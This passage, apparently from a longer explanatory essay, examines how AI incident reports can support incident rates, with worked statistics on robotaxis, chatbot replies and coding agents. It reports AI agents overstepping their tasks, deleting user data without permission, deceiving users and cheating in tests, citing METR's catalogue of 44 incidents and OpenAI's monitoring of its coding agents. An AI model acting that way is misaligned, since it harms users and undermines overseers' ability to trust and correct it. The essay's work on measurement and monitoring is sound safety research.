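A legal deadline might have made little difference. The breach injured nobody, so a threshold like California's would not have covered it. Even if the breach had been covered, a limit of 15 days from discovery would have allowed OpenAI to send its notice on 10 September, provided that it discovered the breach on or after 26 August. A 72-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by at least a week, but would not have shortened the longer delay before discovery.

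In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted a review's recommendation that Australia require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and the government intends to introduce legislation in 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them more willing to report.

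However, if the reporting deadline again runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report and can still comply, just as a carmaker with weak telemetry can under the Standing General Order. OpenAI has proposed a direct remedy in California by asking that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

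## When can incident counts support rates for other AI systems?

Requiring developers to monitor their models, as OpenAI has proposed for California, would produce a fuller list of incidents, but estimating a rate has other requirements. Robotaxis meet most of them, including an event that is easy to recognise and, for Waymo, published mileage. A chatbot, a coding agent or a hiring tool may have neither an easily recognised event nor a published measure of use.

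### Seven conditions

The table lists the conditions an incident count must meet to support a rate, and which uses of the reports work less well when a condition is not met.

| Condition | Why it matters | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable event | Two people with the same facts should reach the same count | Trends and comparisons |
| A reporter who will learn of it | An event that nobody notices produces no report | Early warning, and comparisons between reporters who notice different shares |
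| A stable threshold | A new rule changes the count while the system stays the same | Trends |
| An exposure unit that tracks opportunity for harm | More use brings more incidents | Trends and comparisons |
| A comparator counted the same way | Different definitions can create or hide a gap | Comparisons |
| An identifiable system version | An average over versions can hide a change | Trends, and finding the version to repair |
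| A check independent of the reporter | Without one, nobody can estimate the reporting probability | Early warning if the reporter has a reason to keep quiet, and trust in any rate |

Mengesha and colleagues try to make events recognisable by specifying, before anyone counts, which people or systems to include, what they were exposed to, which kind of event to count, and over what period. This proved hard in their own search for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Its estimate of the number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that were not single incidents, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

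The posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki illustrate disclosure without a fixed threshold. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The company said that the episode resembled others it had already shared and that it was time to define standards for disclosing such incidents (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outsiders could check what happened because the wiki kept an edit history, from which researchers rebuilt the deleted pages, as SiliconANGLE reports. They would have no such record if an agent misbehaved inside a company's own network.

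A version number alone may not identify the system, because the same model is more dangerous with permission to delete files than without it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers and the organisations using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Estimating a rate requires these records for uneventful runs too, since those runs make up most of the denominator.

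Lin and colleagues argue that data collected for monitoring or compliance cannot by themselves show that one system is better than another. They want evaluators to state the claim first and then specify the evidence it needs, including the measured outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use and how events come to be recorded. They also note that the company with the best data has a stake in the result. Excluding that company would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible, so they favour open methods, outside audits and controlled access to data.

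Their argument is convincing for rankings of companies or models. Tracking one system over time is less demanding because it doesn't require an outside comparator. Their most practical advice, which applies to both uses, is that developers should decide what to log before deployment, since nobody can recover exposure data that was never recorded.

### Attempts to add a denominator

Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million miles of automated driving in California between December 2020 and November 2024, which gave 1.67 incidents per million miles. They urge caution in comparing this rate with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles that they give for US drivers. The rate is too high because the incidents come from several places but the miles come only from California. The database also contains near misses and software faults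 that a human driver would never report to the police.

The press ignores most minor collisions, which probably causes a larger error in the opposite direction by making the news-based rate too low. The paper's data also include 793 collision reports that companies sent to California. If only half of those collisions happened during the four years covered by the mileage data, the rate would be about 17 per million miles, ten times the news-based rate.

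The mileage data may be incomplete. It comes from reports on testing and peaks in August 2023, although Waymo's total driverless mileage more than quadrupled the following year. The data probably omits commercial robotaxi trips, in which case some of the later incidents would have no matching miles.

A risk score based on news coverage can rise while incidents fall. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state record dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the news-based risk score rose slightly because the press was writing about Cruise.

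Abraham and colleagues had no mileage to use for deepfakes, so they measured exposure by the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, and the finding held when they changed the weighting and other settings. However, stars don't show how many fake videos people made, and changing the settings can't test how closely stars track that number. Abraham and colleagues describe the result as a pattern in reporting relative to the availability of tools.

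Mengesha and colleagues calculated a fall from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles without adjusting for the June 2025 increase in the reporting threshold. Suppose the new rule removed a third of the filings that would have followed it, and 60% of the year's driving came after the change. Under the old definition, the 2025 rate would then be about 6.8, and the rule would account for about a third of the apparent fall.

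Their estimate of the whole industry's mileage also has a problem. They scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two figures, Waymo's 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. But a company's share of crash reports equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as the rest of the industry.

| Waymo's assumed share | Industry miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | With the threshold adjustment |
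|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Average of the two, as published | 187 million | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | 9.3 |

In the last row, the fall from 9.4 almost disappears. The published direction may still be right, but it depends on these assumptions more than the paper's 91% probability suggests.

### Choosing what to divide by

Chatbots, agents and decision systems have no obvious equivalent of a mile. The best unit depends on the harm.

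| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as emotional dependence | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Conversations | Dangerous answers | Most conversations offer no opportunity for the harm |
| Tasks | Comparing an agent with a person doing the same work | Tasks may become longer and harder as agents improve |
| Agent-hours | Agents that run continuously | A faster agent does more in an hour |
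| Actions with write access | Deleted data, unwanted payments, break-ins | An agent that takes many needless steps looks safer |
| Decisions | Hiring, lending, police identification | Many wrong decisions never come to light |

For a chatbot's incident rate, conversations are usually a better denominator than users, but only conversations in which the harm could occur should count. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 dangerous replies in 100,000 conversations with people in crisis, among 100 million conversations of all kinds. If the number of crisis conversations doubles and the total stays the same, there will be about 40 dangerous replies. The rate across all conversations doubles, even though the chatbot handles crises as well as before.

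Incident rates for coding agents depend heavily on which actions are counted in the denominator. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a sample of 998,481 tool calls, single steps in which an agent runs code, uses another program or sends a message. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible, so the rate of irreversible damage per tool call is 1/125 of the rate per irreversible action. If agents move into work where 1.6% of actions are irreversible, the rate per tool call will double even if each irreversible action is as safe as before.

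Tool calls also give more weight to agents that work in many small steps. If one agent needs 20 calls for a task and another needs 100, and both cause one incident per 10,000 tasks, the second agent's rate per call is a fifth of the first's. Comparing rates per task is fairer, but developers can't always count tasks. Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests that a customer's agent sends, so it can count that agent's calls but not its whole sessions.

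Hours of use are a flawed measure of exposure because, as Anthropic notes, a more capable model may finish the same work faster, and several agents can work at once. Incidents per hour could then rise while incidents per task fall. The number of users is an even rougher measure, because it would give someone who tried a system for an afternoon the same weight as someone who ran it all week. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but a count of users would not reflect differences in their hours.

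Supervision also changes with experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. An agent could cause more incidents per action because its users stopped checking each action. Analysts should therefore separate supervised from unsupervised actions, just as they separate robotaxi miles with and without a safety driver.

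Error rates for decision systems can be hard to estimate even when a computer records every decision, because some wrong decisions are never identified. A lender, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. The number of decisions may also be unavailable. Mengesha and colleagues wanted a rate of wrongful arrests after facial-recognition searches. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who make most of them. The researchers instead used the estimated share of jurisdictions with the technology as the denominator, which counts a jurisdiction that makes ten searches a year the same as one that makes ten thousand. They declined to say whether the risk had risen or fallen.

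Rates of deliberate misuse are even harder to estimate. The denominator is the number of attempted attacks, but attackers don't report their attempts and many failed attempts leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues again gave no verdict on AI-enabled break-ins at large financial firms.

### Rates that developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. One figure can't be converted into the other because they measure different events in different units.

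Both figures describe what users write, so they measure opportunities for harm rather than bad replies. For replies in real use, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of those that don't fully meet its standards. In these conversations, that could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the published data don't show which is closer.

The event is also hard to judge. Clinicians who graded replies on mental health and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Because the conversations are so rare, small errors in an automated detector have large effects. Suppose that 500 of a million messages really contain signs of suicidal intent. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages would flag about 1,400, of which 400 are real. If an update halved the false alarms, the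 total would fall to about 900, and the published rate would drop by more than a third with no change in what people write. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with the ones it has already published.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how many such conversations between Americans and chatbots of all kinds included a harmful reply. They estimated 2.4 million in 2024, out of about 4 million conversations in which people sought support, and 4 million out of about 12 million in 2025. These estimates imply that the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell by about 45%. But they took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. Their estimates of the number of conversations with a harmful reply are therefore probably much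 too high.

The estimated fall doesn't draw on incident data either. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing by conversations returns the same share. Their trend therefore reflects test results for successive models, weighted by how much people used each one. It is useful evidence that newer models reply better, but it is not a rate of observed harm.

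Anthropic's 0.8% figure also measures opportunity. Its own model, Claude, judged which actions were irreversible, and the company often can't tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports both a count and a denominator, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate testing.

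### Four systems against the conditions

| Condition | Robotaxis | Surgical robots | Medical chatbot | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable event | Yes | Injuries yes, malfunctions less so | Seldom | Deleted data yes, deception less so |
| Reporter learns of it | Usually, from sensors | Usually, staff are present | Seldom | Only if somebody searches the logs |
| Stable threshold | For the most serious crashes | The law yes, the maker's practice no | No | No |
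| Suitable exposure unit | Miles, where published | Operations | Health conversations, mostly unpublished | Risky actions, mostly unpublished |
| Matching comparator | Yes, after much work | Not in the reports | No | No |
| Identifiable version | The company knows, the public may not | Usually the model of robot | The developer knows | The model yes, its tools and permissions often not |
| Independent check | Police, insurers, press | Hospitals | Little beyond lawsuits | Sometimes the victims |

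Robotaxis are the only system in the table whose incident reports can support a comparison with people, and this is mainly true of Waymo. The reports for surgical robots support a rate of harm per operation, but not a comparison with people.

A medical chatbot meets almost none of the conditions in the table. If it tells a man with chest pain that he has heartburn, and he stays at home and dies, the company sees only that the conversation ended. Exposure is also growing fast. In a December 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. Complaints could therefore double because of increased use alone.

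Incident reports are poorly suited to estimating a chatbot's error rate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers when a harm is too private or diffuse for individual reports. A developer could have doctors grade a random sample of health conversations. If they found no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations, the rate of dangerous answers would almost certainly be below 0.1%. This would measure bad advice rather than injuries, since the doctors couldn't see what users did next.

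Software agents are more promising because each action can leave a log entry, so a developer could count both the incidents and the opportunities for them. The hard parts are choosing an event that people recognise and finding out how many cases the reports miss.

### From agent reports to an interval

Suppose a developer wants to know how often version 2 of its coding agent destroys data the user had not allowed it to touch. Each run in which this happens counts as one incident, however many files the agent deletes. The developer receives 84 reports about version 2 in three months.

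| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | | 84 |
| Merge updates and reports of the same run | 27 | 57 |
| Drop deliberate tests | 12 | 45 |
| Drop cases in which the user had approved the deletion | 9 | 36 |

The logs record about 120 million actions that could have deleted or overwritten data. Some customers don't mark their tests, so the number of such actions in real use could be between 96 and 150 million.

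An auditor then estimates the reporting probability. Reading random logs would take too long, since at one incident per two million actions the auditor would have to check 40 million actions to find 20 incidents. The auditor instead asks customers when they had to restore data from a backup after using the agent. This turns up 20 incidents, 12 of which the developer already had on its list, so the reporting probability is about 0.6:

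rate = 36 ÷ (120 × 0.6) = 0.5 incidents per million actions

With only 20 incidents in the audit, the reporting probability is uncertain by a factor of about 1.43. The three sources of error combine as they do for crash rates:

| Source of error | Factor | Interval per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 36 incidents | 1.39 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Exposure | 1.25 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Reporting probability | 1.43 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
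| All three | 1.70 | 0.29 to 0.85 |

Without the audit, the developer would have published a rate of 0.3 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42, which excludes the better estimate of 0.5. Even 0.5 may be too low. Customers who had to restore a backup are probably more likely than others to complain, so the true reporting probability may be below 0.6.

Comparing versions is easier because errors in reporting and logging can cancel. Suppose version 1 had 40 incidents, defined the same way, in 200 million actions. The reported rates per million actions are 0.2 for version 1 and 0.3 for version 2, a ratio of 1.5. If customers reported the same share of incidents for both versions and the logs were equally accurate, only chance would make this ratio differ from the true one. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.96 to 2.4. Version 2 is therefore probably worse, but because the interval includes 1,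 the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the versions would have given a rate of 0.24 and hidden the difference.

The developer still couldn't say whether its agent is safer than a competitor's or than a human programmer. That would require an audit of the competitor's reports too, and a record of how often programmers delete the wrong data while doing similar work.

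### What counts can do without a rate

Even without an estimated rate, incident reports can give early warning of problems with AI agents, as they do with cars. Lin and colleagues accept this when they call monitoring data valuable for detecting and fixing failures.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Its counts are a poor basis for ranking companies. Of the 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models and three from OpenAI, so a ranking would penalise the company that disclosed more. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting cases from a larger number of cheating attempts.

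The catalogue is still useful for deciding which safeguards to build. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, which gives developers a reason to use it whatever the incident rate. The catalogue is weaker evidence that agents don't erase their logs, because an agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear in it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

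Repeated incidents are worth reporting too, though OpenAI's disclosure criteria may leave them out. A second case shows that the first was not a one-off, and a case after a repair suggests that the repair didn't work.

A rough idea of exposure is often enough to decide whether a rise in reports needs investigating. Anthropic said that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If reports of deleted files had also doubled in those weeks, the extra users could explain the rise. Greater use could explain a tenfold rise only if the average user had also done about five times as much risky work with the agent, which is unlikely enough in six weeks to justify an investigation.
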